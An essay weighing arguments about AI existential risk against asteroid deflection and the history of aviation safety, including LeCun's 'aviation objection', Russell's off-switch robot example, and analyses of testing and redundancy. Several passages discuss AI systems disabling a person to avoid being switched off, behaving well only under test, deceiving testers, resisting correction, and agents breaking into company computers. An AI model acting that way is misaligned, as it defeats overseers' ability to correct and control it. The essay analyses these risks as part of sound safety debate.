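A small push has about three times the effect one might expect. Suppose an asteroid moves around the Sun at speed *v* in a nearly circular orbit, and a spacecraft speeds it up by a small amount Δ*v*. The orbit gets larger by a fraction 2Δ*v*/*v*. The time an asteroid takes to go round depends on the size of its orbit raised to the power 3/2, so each circuit takes longer by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*. In a time *t* the asteroid travels a distance *vt*, and it falls behind its old schedule by that fraction of the distance:

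shift along the orbit ≈ 3 × Δ*v* × *t*

Speeding an asteroid up makes it arrive late, because its new orbit is longer. Moving it by one Earth radius (6,371 km) with ten years' warning takes a change in speed of about 7 mm/s, or 25 metres an hour. With one year's warning, it takes about 7 cm/s. These figures are rough, because real orbits are often far from circular and Earth's gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise just miss.

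NASA tested the idea on 26 September 2022. Its 580 kg DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151 m asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at 6.1 km/s. Neither asteroid was a threat to Earth. NASA had said it would count a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as a success. The impact shortened the period from 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) notes that this was more than models had predicted. Rock and dust flew off the asteroid and pushed it the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket.

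The rule that gives the factor of three can also be used to calculate how much DART changed Dimorphos's speed. The impact shortened its orbit around Didymos by 33 minutes, or 4.6%, so its speed changed by a third of that, about 1.5%. Dimorphos was orbiting at about 17.4 cm/s, so the change was about 2.7 mm/s. A similar hit on an asteroid of that size heading for Earth would take about 25 years to shift it by one Earth radius.

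Larger asteroids are much harder to move. An asteroid 1 km across has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting it with ten years' warning would take something like 700 DARTs. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, and one that size would take a thousand times as many. Nuclear explosives are the usual proposal for such cases, but nobody has tested them on an asteroid. Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio warn that an explosion might break the asteroid into fragments that still hit Earth, and that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material.

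So nobody has shown how to deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, which is the kind Tegmark describes. Space agencies have successfully tested deflection on a smaller asteroid, but they have no spacecraft ready even for those.

Scientists also need to explain DART's result before anyone can rely on the method. ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and found that the impact had flattened one whole side into a crater. Dimorphos, which used to keep the same face towards Didymos, is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the pair. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Hera will move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior.

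AI safety has no equivalent of the deflection formula, so nobody can calculate how much a year of research, or a given test, reduces the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, comes closest with a deliberately simple model. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent), and that each further year of research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. If he is right, a year's delay lowers the risk by far more than the 0.0001% he estimates it adds through extra exposure to asteroids and other natural dangers. He also counts man-made dangers such as engineered diseases, which grow during a delay and might change this conclusion.

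McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the one percentage point matters most. The factor of three in the deflection formula comes from the laws of motion, and DART tested pushing an asteroid with a spacecraft. No experiment has measured the value of a year of AI safety research, which could be close to zero if researchers are working on the wrong problem. More warning would probably still help with AI, but only if people use the time well, whereas a push already given to an asteroid keeps working without further effort.

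### Can anyone put a number on AI risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, or calculate from a theory of how the event would come about. If neither is possible, the forecaster can only make a judgement and express it as a number.

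Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope surveys, which show how often asteroids of each size hit Earth, and from the laws of motion, which show where a particular asteroid is going. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of extinction by AI can't be estimated in either way, because there are no similar enough past cases to count and no theory precise enough to calculate from. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which nobody can check for an event that has never happened. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

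Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason. They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* in reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home someone who is having one is a much worse mistake. He thinks wrongly dismissing the danger from AI would be the worse mistake too, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to set it aside.

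Price also argues that decision-makers don't need objective probabilities before they act. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The managers had to decide whether to launch even though nobody had a reliable estimate.

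This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an uncertain risk can be ignored. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using these numbers to justify burdensome restrictions. "Take this seriously" can mean paying for research, testing models or banning a whole line of work, and a government can't choose among these using only a rule about the burden of proof. The *Challenger* engineers asked for a short delay because of a specific fault in one part, and few people would accept an indefinite halt to all space flight on the same evidence.

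Price recognises a version of this difficulty. If tiny probabilities of huge disasters always counted, anyone could block almost anything with a wild enough story. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those estimates, and his reply works only if the estimates are at least somewhat reliable.

He also suggests one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. That is roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, given about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. Nobody could show that an AI system meets this limit, for the same reason that nobody can show that the risk is 10%.

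The dispute matters most when people compare AI with other dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in 1,000,000 per century, and from misaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. On those figures, an AI catastrophe is about 100,000 times as likely. McAleese points out that Ord's estimate for AI assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk, so it would be higher without one.

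The two estimates differ in kind, because there is no record of superintelligence to check an estimate against. Ord's figure for asteroids could be wrong by a factor of ten, but astronomers could show him why. His figure for natural dangers as a whole, 1 in 10,000 per century, is also supported by humanity's survival for about 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humans each century, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 74%. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to examine it if humans had died out.

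Even so, if Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a thousand times too high, AI is still 100 times as dangerous as asteroids. That is enough to show that a world that searches for asteroids should also study AI risk, but not how much anyone should give up to reduce that risk.

The two risks also differ in timing. Asteroid risk builds up slowly and is about the same from one century to the next, while McAleese treats the risk from superintelligence as a spike around the time people first build it. If that is right, governments can't learn much about when to act from the average risk per century, and most of the useful work has to be done before the spike.

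### Which differences weaken the case for action?

Nobody causes an asteroid, but people build AI and can decide not to. That gives AI policy an option that asteroid defence lacks, and it means somebody can be held responsible. The case for action is no weaker for this difference. LeCun would say the difference also makes catastrophe less likely, because people will not deploy a machine they can see is dangerous. He may be right, but his argument only justifies a lower estimate of the risk, and it depends on people seeing the danger in time.

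The companies that would have to stop building AI hope to profit from it, which is a reason to expect resistance and to prefer enforceable rules to appeals for restraint. Their profits are not an argument against action, because they do not make a dangerous system any safer. AI's benefits to everyone else do weaken the case for long delays, especially if the risk is small, but they hardly weaken the case for research and testing, which cost much less.

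Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might respond to attempts to control it, by behaving well during tests or by resisting correction. If advanced AI turns out like that, the case for action is stronger, and the action has to come earlier, while the systems are still too weak to resist. DART was a fair test of deflection because the same physical laws govern harmless and dangerous asteroids, but tests on harmless AI systems may not show how dangerous ones would behave. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own can reasonably ignore this difference.

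The biggest weakness in Tegmark's asteroid argument is that there is no agreed way to make superintelligence safe. People support a deflection mission because they expect it to work. Without a method for AI, the case for a large programme to fix the problem is much weaker, because the money might achieve nothing. The case for looking for a method is stronger, and so is the case for not building the dangerous system until someone has found one. The AI equivalent of a deflection mission is therefore a research programme, perhaps with a pause in development while it runs.

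### Sagan and Ostro's warning

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a reckless government could find many to redirect. Sagan and Ostro feared that deflection technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids, because large impacts are rare and people readily misuse powerful weapons.

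Even a good-faith attempt to deflect an asteroid can endanger people who were previously safe. Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio describe a state that pushes an asteroid only part of the way, so that it misses one country and hits another. It is unclear under international law who would owe the second country compensation.

Some AI safety work has the same problem. Methods that make a model do what its operator wants would also help an operator who wants to seize power. A company may also build a very powerful system to defend people against other companies' systems, and so create the danger it fears. But Sagan and Ostro's argument depends on the natural risk being small. If asteroids have a one in a million chance per century of ending civilisation, even a slightly larger chance of misuse would make deflection technology more dangerous than the asteroids. If AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation,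 safety research would have to be very easy to misuse before it did more harm than good.

Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids but warned against building a deflection system prematurely. That plan is sensible for large asteroids, because a good catalogue would probably give decades of warning. It would be a poor plan for AI, because there is no such catalogue and the warning might come too late to start looking for a way to prevent the harm.

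## What does the aviation objection claim?

LeCun has been making his case since at least 2016, mostly a sentence or two at a time, in posts, interviews and arguments on social media. Its strongest version is roughly that nobody has a credible design for a machine as intelligent as a human, so nobody can say how one would fail. On this view, once engineers have a design, they will build weak versions, see what goes wrong and fix it. They won't give power to a version they haven't tested, because they are sensible and have every reason to avoid a disaster. Accidents will hurt some people along the way, as they did with early airliners, but killing everyone would take a longer series of blunders than competent people make.

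The aviation objection makes five claims: that safety work is premature, that safety comes from correcting mistakes, that nobody will deploy an untested system at full scale, that mistakes will hurt some people but not everyone, and that the builders have the skill and motive to get it right.

### The five claims

LeCun thinks safety work is premature because there is nothing yet to make safe. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread from 2019 in which he wrote that, without "a hint of a beginning of a design", the participants were arguing about the sex of angels. (It is an unlucky phrase. According to legend, the theologians of Constantinople were debating that subject in 1453 while the Ottoman army besieged the city.)

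He expects engineers to make mistakes and correct them. In the same thread, he listed jetliners that lost their wings and cars without seat belts as examples. Thousands of passengers died while engineers learned this way, as TIME's editors pointed out. Those deaths are consistent with his view, since he admits that people will get hurt, but they mean that trial and error is acceptable only if each error is small enough to learn from.

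LeCun also expects people to hold back from building unsafe AI. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told reporters in Paris (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). On Twitter that year, he wrote that at worst nobody would find a way to make the systems safe, so nobody would deploy them. A commenter in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* pointed out that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". If LeCun means the first, he should want good tests for danger and institutions able to halt a project, because his prediction depends on them.

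LeCun has mostly asserted his view of how bad the mistakes could be. A comment under jai's *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be* quotes him as saying that imperfect safety would bring "a risk that is worth the benefits, like driving, flying, or paying online". Driving kills more than a million people a year without threatening the species, because a crash in one city doesn't cause crashes in all the others. LeCun's comparison holds only if AI accidents are separate in the same way. In the 2019 thread he wrote only that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

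LeCun has said most about the builders' competence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a post in which he said an AI takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. A critic's account of a 2023 public debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, describes his main argument there as a similar claim that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it.

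The word "conjunction" is important because several protections would all have to fail. In 2019 LeCun listed five: a robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has finished its task, designers will put safeguards into its objective, they will be able to add more later, the machine will be physically vulnerable, and, if all that fails, people can build a second AI whose only job is to neutralise the first. He had also proposed the second AI in 2016, in a passage he marked as not really serious. If each protection fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000.

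The protections may not be independent. A company in a hurry might neglect several at once, and an AI able to deceive its testers might get past several. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A 1% chance of one that defeats all five would make the risk about one in 100, a thousand times higher. A commenter in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, and more* noted that LeCun's ideas resemble existing lines of safety research, and that each one is much harder than it looks.

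In the 2019 thread, Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but that Russell was not.

### The machine LeCun would build

LeCun is confident partly because of a design of his own. He told TIME that engineers could hard-wire a system's objectives so that "by construction" it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

Today's language models don't work like this. They generate text piece by piece, and companies fine-tune them (train them further on selected examples) to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get round the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported that LeCun said in Seoul that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain such models completely. 박 reported that he said at the same event that companies can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are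 consistent if fine-tuning helps but isn't enough.

His alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, would choose its actions in four steps:

1. An operator gives the system a task. Its guardrails are already built in.
2. The system imagines a series of actions, and a component called a world model predicts what state the world would be in afterwards.
3. It scores that predicted state against the task and against every guardrail.
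4. It discards any plan that would break a guardrail and carries out the best of the rest.

Russell set a problem in the 2019 thread that shows what a guardrail does. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. A person may switch it off on the way, with probability *p*, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, even without malice or a survival instinct.

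LeCun answered that only a fool would leave out the safeguard. Suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for disabling a person. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *c*, so the robot does it only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Since *p* can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 or more removes the incentive.

LeCun is right about this robot, but its designers knew about the button. In the conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Russell said that people who put a thousand terms into an objective would probably leave out another million. A powerful system will often push the omitted terms to extremes if that helps it achieve the objective. Russell said that nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things to protect, because nobody is thinking of changing it.

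LeCun replies that writing guardrails is like writing laws, which people have done for thousands of years. He adds that machines should be easier to govern because engineers can change their objectives directly. That is a real advantage, but companies and their lawyers often find gaps in laws, and a superintelligent system would presumably be better at finding them.

The "by construction" guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only plans that the system *predicts* will break a guardrail. If the world model doesn't predict that a child will grab the hot cup, the plan passes. Searching through many plans makes this worse, because the search favours plans that score well, including those that score well only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

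Bengio raised a related problem in the 2019 debate. LeCun had suggested that one AI could set the objectives of another, as in a pair of networks where one generates images and the other rates whether they look real. Bengio answered that if the rating network stays fixed, the generator ends up repeatedly producing one kind of output that gets a good rating.

Nobody has yet shown that the design works in a capable system. LeCun's company is developing the world model with a method that learns to predict the important features of what happens next and ignores details such as individual pixels. JRJ notes that the model still has to be proven able to predict and plan reliably in complicated real settings, and that LeCun conceded that building in the safety checks is not simple, though he considers it an engineering task. The companies with the most capable systems are still building on language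 models. Even if LeCun's design is safe, it won't protect people who use a different one.

### Pinker's bridge

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader version of the objection that doesn't depend on any particular design. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he wrote that engineers develop AI like any other technology, step by step, testing it before use and adjusting it for safety. He borrowed Russell's line that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" and just call it building bridges, and concluded that beneficial AI is likewise simply AI.

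Pinker finds the usual disaster stories self-refuting. They assume that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that the machine can rearrange matter but can't work out what its owner meant. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he accused Russell and others of a "two-step", in which they imagine a technology with no safeguards and then announce that it needs some. He noted that even his food processor has a safety guard. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* adds that prophets of doom overlook the norms and institutions that societies use to control their machines.

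Russell answered him in the Future of Life Institute conversation by saying that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a design could fail. A nuclear engineer can ask what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another, and nobody thinks the engineer is against electricity. Russell compared solving the problem without mentioning it to the behaviour of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. Civil engineers can leave out the words "that don't fall down" only because they work so hard to make sure that what they build stays up.

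He also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums in the 1990s and still missed an arithmetic fault. Testing a system more capable than its testers would be far harder, because they would have to foresee all the ways it might use the world to reach its goal.

Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He and Pinker differ less about the likely outcome than about what will produce it. Pinker treats safety as something engineers do anyway, while Russell thinks they will do it only if somebody keeps raising the problem. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but he still thought that stories about machines giving everyone tumours to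 cure cancer had little to do with ordinary safety engineering.

He has a point about the stories. The best test of the underlying claim is a less dramatic case that LeCun himself raised in 2019, when he worked at Facebook. He said the company had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks some years earlier, and that this showed people could change a bad objective. Russell asked why it had stopped. The objective was wrong, and Facebook had put it into a system that reached billions of people. I think both men are right, but about different claims. Facebook did correct its mistake, as LeCun predicts, but after competent people had deployed it at full scale, which he says they won't do.

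Pinker's examples of built-in safety have a similar history. He lists the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, among the things designers include in a car. American carmakers began fitting converters widely in the mid-1970s, more than sixty years after the Model T, because Congress had passed a law on emissions.

### Is it still too early?

LeCun wrote in 2016 that any danger was at least a few decades away. Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this was probably right and that people like him had been saying so all along. They agreed about the date but disagreed about whether to start work. By 2025, LeCun had shortened his forecast to perhaps a decade.

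Some of his more specific claims no longer hold. In 2024, according to TechSpot's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse*, he said that language models lacked reasoning and planning and were not as smart as a house cat. At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* in January 2025, he said they were incapable of reasoning or complex planning. By 2026, AI systems built on language models were solving open problems in mathematics and completing software projects that would take a skilled person days. LeCun could say that these systems have too many additions to count as plain language models. That might save his claim about the architecture, but the systems can still reason and plan.

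He has adjusted his position. He said in Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, that current AI mostly reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software. Software is a very large exception, since banks, hospitals and AI companies run on it.

LeCun still defends the claim that AI doesn't understand the physical world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that nobody has built a "level five" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could. This is still true. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in places and conditions their operators have approved. In 2016 LeCun had written that "your car will soon drive itself better than you can drive it". In 2025 he predicted that a new kind of architecture would emerge within three to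 five years, so by 2030 at the latest.

The gap is good evidence that AI has not reached human level in every domain, but much weaker evidence that safety work can wait. A system that can't load a dishwasher can still break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Another of LeCun's arguments in Seoul counts against waiting. He said that any system acting in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody can make sure it will act safely. He thinks language models can't do this reliably, yet companies already let agents built on them write code and operate computers. If he is right, people are using systems that lack something he considers necessary for safety. He could still argue that those systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but there would already be safety problems to work on.

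Even the turbojet is a less helpful example than LeCun supposes. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed a patent for one in January 1930, the year LeCun usually gives, and ran the first engine in 1937. Whittle could not have explained in 1930 how to make a jet airliner safe, but he could have named some of the problems, such as finding a metal for the turbine blades that would survive the heat, and somebody could have started working on them.

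In Seoul, LeCun claimed that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided people set proper safety standards. This goes further than his turbojet comparison, in which he said only that AI would become safe eventually. The claim depends heavily on its condition. Aviation has detailed standards and a long record of flights to judge them against, and nobody has either for superintelligence. According to 박, LeCun reasons that AI progresses gradually across many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers won't appear suddenly. If LeCun is right, people should get some warning, but gradual progress doesn't show that AI is safer than a jet.

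### Airliners, airships and Freon

Critics also object that LeCun chose aircraft knowing that they had turned out safe. This is survivorship bias, in which looking only at successes makes success seem more common than it is. In the standard example, the statistician Abraham Wald advised the American military during the Second World War to strengthen its bombers where the returning planes had the fewest holes, because the planes hit in those places had not come back.

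In 1930, someone choosing a promising technology might well have picked the airship. That October, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its first overseas voyage, killing 48 people. Airlines gave up on passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and engineers never got the chance to make them as safe as modern airliners.

Or they might have picked Freon, the first of the CFCs, a family of chemicals used in refrigerators. Its inventor, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated it in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle, to show that it wasn't poisonous or flammable. It was much safer than the gases it replaced, but CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer. Midgley had also developed leaded petrol, which poisoned people for most of a century. Asbestos also has a terrible safety record.

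The same criticism applies to LeCun's related argument that people once panicked about writing, printing and trains, because a list of false alarms leaves out the justified ones.

The best reply is that the selection is part of how technology becomes safe. People repair the machines they can and abandon the others. Passengers stopped flying in airships, and governments eventually banned CFCs and leaded petrol. LeCun only has to show that people get rid of dangerous technologies before they do irreparable harm, not that every technology becomes safe. This fits his remark that people just won't build an unsafe AI.

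It is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from engineers' skill to people's ability to notice harm and withdraw a product in time. That ability varies a lot. Airship fires were obvious, and travellers had other ways to cross the Atlantic. Leaded petrol did its damage slowly and made money for its sellers, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. CFCs caused no accident to investigate, because the refrigerators that used them worked properly. Two chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. People avoided much worse damage because the chemists had studied the danger in theory first, which is closer to Russell's method than to LeCun's.

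Aircraft still disprove the claim that a complicated and dangerous machine can't become safe unless its makers solve the whole safety problem in advance, because one counterexample is enough, however LeCun chose it. But to show that AI will turn out like airliners rather than airships or Freon, he has to identify what made airliners safe and show that AI has it too.

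## How did flying become safe?

Flying became safe over about a century. Engineers investigated crashes, fixed what had gone wrong and changed their designs slowly enough for the fixes to stay useful. Governments set up bodies to approve new aircraft, investigate accidents and ground unsafe aircraft. More than 30,000 people died in jet airliners in that time.

### The record

The earliest figures are for accidents per mile flown. *One Accident*, a New Zealand newspaper item from 1930, reports British Air Ministry figures for accidents that killed or injured someone on board. There was one for about every 357,000 miles flown between 1919 and 1924, and one for every 1,279,000 miles between 1925 and 1929. The Mackinac Center, an American think tank, gives a similar rate for the United States in 1928 and 1929, about one accident per million miles. At that rate, US airlines would have had more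 than 7,000 accidents in 2010. They had 28, one of them fatal, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. In 1960 they had 17 fatal accidents while flying less than a sixth as far as in 2010.

Accidents cluster around takeoff and landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. This makes flights a better measure than miles, and most organisations now count accidents per million flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969.

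The rate for 2025, the latest full year, depends on which flights and accidents each source counts. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets, nearly all of them Western-built. It leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counts scheduled flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also includes charter flights.

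| Source | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Flights | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 3 | 35.2 million | 0.09 |
| ICAO | 4 | 38 million | 0.11 |
| IATA | 8 | 38.7 million | 0.21 |

Even the highest of these rates is less than a hundredth of the rate for jets in 1959. The trend is clearer over longer periods than from one year to the next. ICAO counted fewer fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024 but more deaths, mostly because of the Air India crash. IATA found one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated a passenger's risk of death at one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (reported in Fortune, 2025).

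Many people died as flying became safe. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 645 fatal accidents since 1959, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It cruised much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Each flight stretched the fuselage slightly and then let it relax. Metal that goes through this cycle many times can crack under a load it would easily bear once. Engineers call this fatigue.

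On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets while investigators looked for the cause. They did not find it, so de Havilland made dozens of changes to deal with every cause its engineers thought likely, such as an engine fire. BOAC resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up, south of Naples, and killed 21 people. This time the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

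Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. (Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split instead of exploding.) This Comet had already made 1,221 real flights. After another 1,836 simulated ones, its cabin tore open from the corner of a window. The Royal Navy had meanwhile raised much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed, and investigators found that that plane's cabin had also failed from fatigue, at the corner of a roof opening for a radio aerial.

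De Havilland had tested for fatigue by putting one section of fuselage through more than 16,000 pressure cycles, yet the Elba aircraft failed after fewer than 1,300 flights. Its engineers had earlier used the same section to check the cabin's strength, by raising the pressure to about twice the normal level. This slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, which happened to make the section much more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

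The British inquiry published its findings, so de Havilland's competitors learned from them too. Airliner windows now have well-rounded corners, and manufacturers run fatigue tests on airframes that have not already been overloaded. De Havilland brought out a redesigned Comet in 1958, but Boeing's 707 soon took most of the market.

The Comet's history supports the view that engineers learn from failure, but it also shows that a crash alone may not be enough to learn from. After the first one, investigators still needed wreckage, a surviving aircraft to test and several months without flights. Passengers died because BOAC resumed flying before anyone knew the cause.

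### How a regulator certifies an airliner

Certification is a regulator's formal finding, before an aircraft enters service, that its design meets safety requirements. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this, in roughly six steps:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers a whole design, and agrees with the FAA which rules apply.
2. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade every failure by its effect, from a nuisance to the loss of the aircraft.
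3. They set a limit on how often each failure may happen. The worse the effect, the lower the limit. A catastrophic failure may happen about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one.
4. The manufacturer shows that the design meets these limits, using calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. For example, engineers bend the wings with one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service.
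5. The FAA reviews the evidence and issues the type certificate. Each aircraft the manufacturer builds then needs its own certificate to show that it matches the design.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer and the airlines have to report serious faults, and the FAA can order repairs.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple budget. Suppose an airline type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose also that 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft. If each of them happens once in a billion hours, the expected number of crashes over the life of the fleet is

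100 failures × 10,000,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1

The limit applies to each type of failure separately, so airliners can crash more often than once in a billion hours. Boeing's totals since 1959 work out to about one fatal accident per 3 million flight hours. They include early jets and crashes that began with pilots, weather or air traffic control rather than a broken part.

The one-in-a-billion requirement does not cover software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Regulators instead check how carefully the developers specified, wrote and tested the code. This is sensible, because nobody knows how to measure such a low failure rate in software, but careful work is only indirect evidence that the code is safe.

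### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. All the Western-built jets in Boeing's records have together flown only about 2 billion hours since 1959.

Even a test that lasted a billion hours without a failure would not quite be enough, because the equipment might have been lucky. Suppose a part fails with probability *p* in any given hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below

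3 ÷ *n*

Suppose engineers test a system for 10,000 hours and nothing goes wrong. They can then rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 hours, which is 300,000 times as high as one in a billion hours. To rule out rates above one in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would cut this to about 342 years, if the copies and the test conditions matched those in service.

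In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method solves this problem for software. They found that tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then projecting the trend forward, still takes far too much testing. They also questioned having separate teams write several versions of a program, because it works only if the versions fail independently.

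Testing can still show that a design is bad, and a few thousand hours of it will usually reveal common faults. But it cannot distinguish a system that fails once in a million hours from one that fails once in a billion.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers get past this limit with redundancy, which means fitting spare parts that can take over if others fail. Suppose a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing during some period, which a test can realistically establish. If two such parts work side by side and fail independently, the chance that both fail is

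0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. The second part has made the system 10,000 times more reliable, at least on paper.

Now suppose 1% of failures are common-cause failures, which disable both parts. The chance of losing both this way is 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million, about 100 times higher than before. Finding and removing the shared cause would help much more than making each part more reliable. The 1% is very hard to measure, because joint failures are so rare that engineers would need the same impossibly long tests to observe them.

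John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol who studies high-risk technology, has collected cases in which backups failed together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982, after it flew into a cloud of volcanic ash that clogged them. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines at a lower altitude and landed safely in Jakarta.

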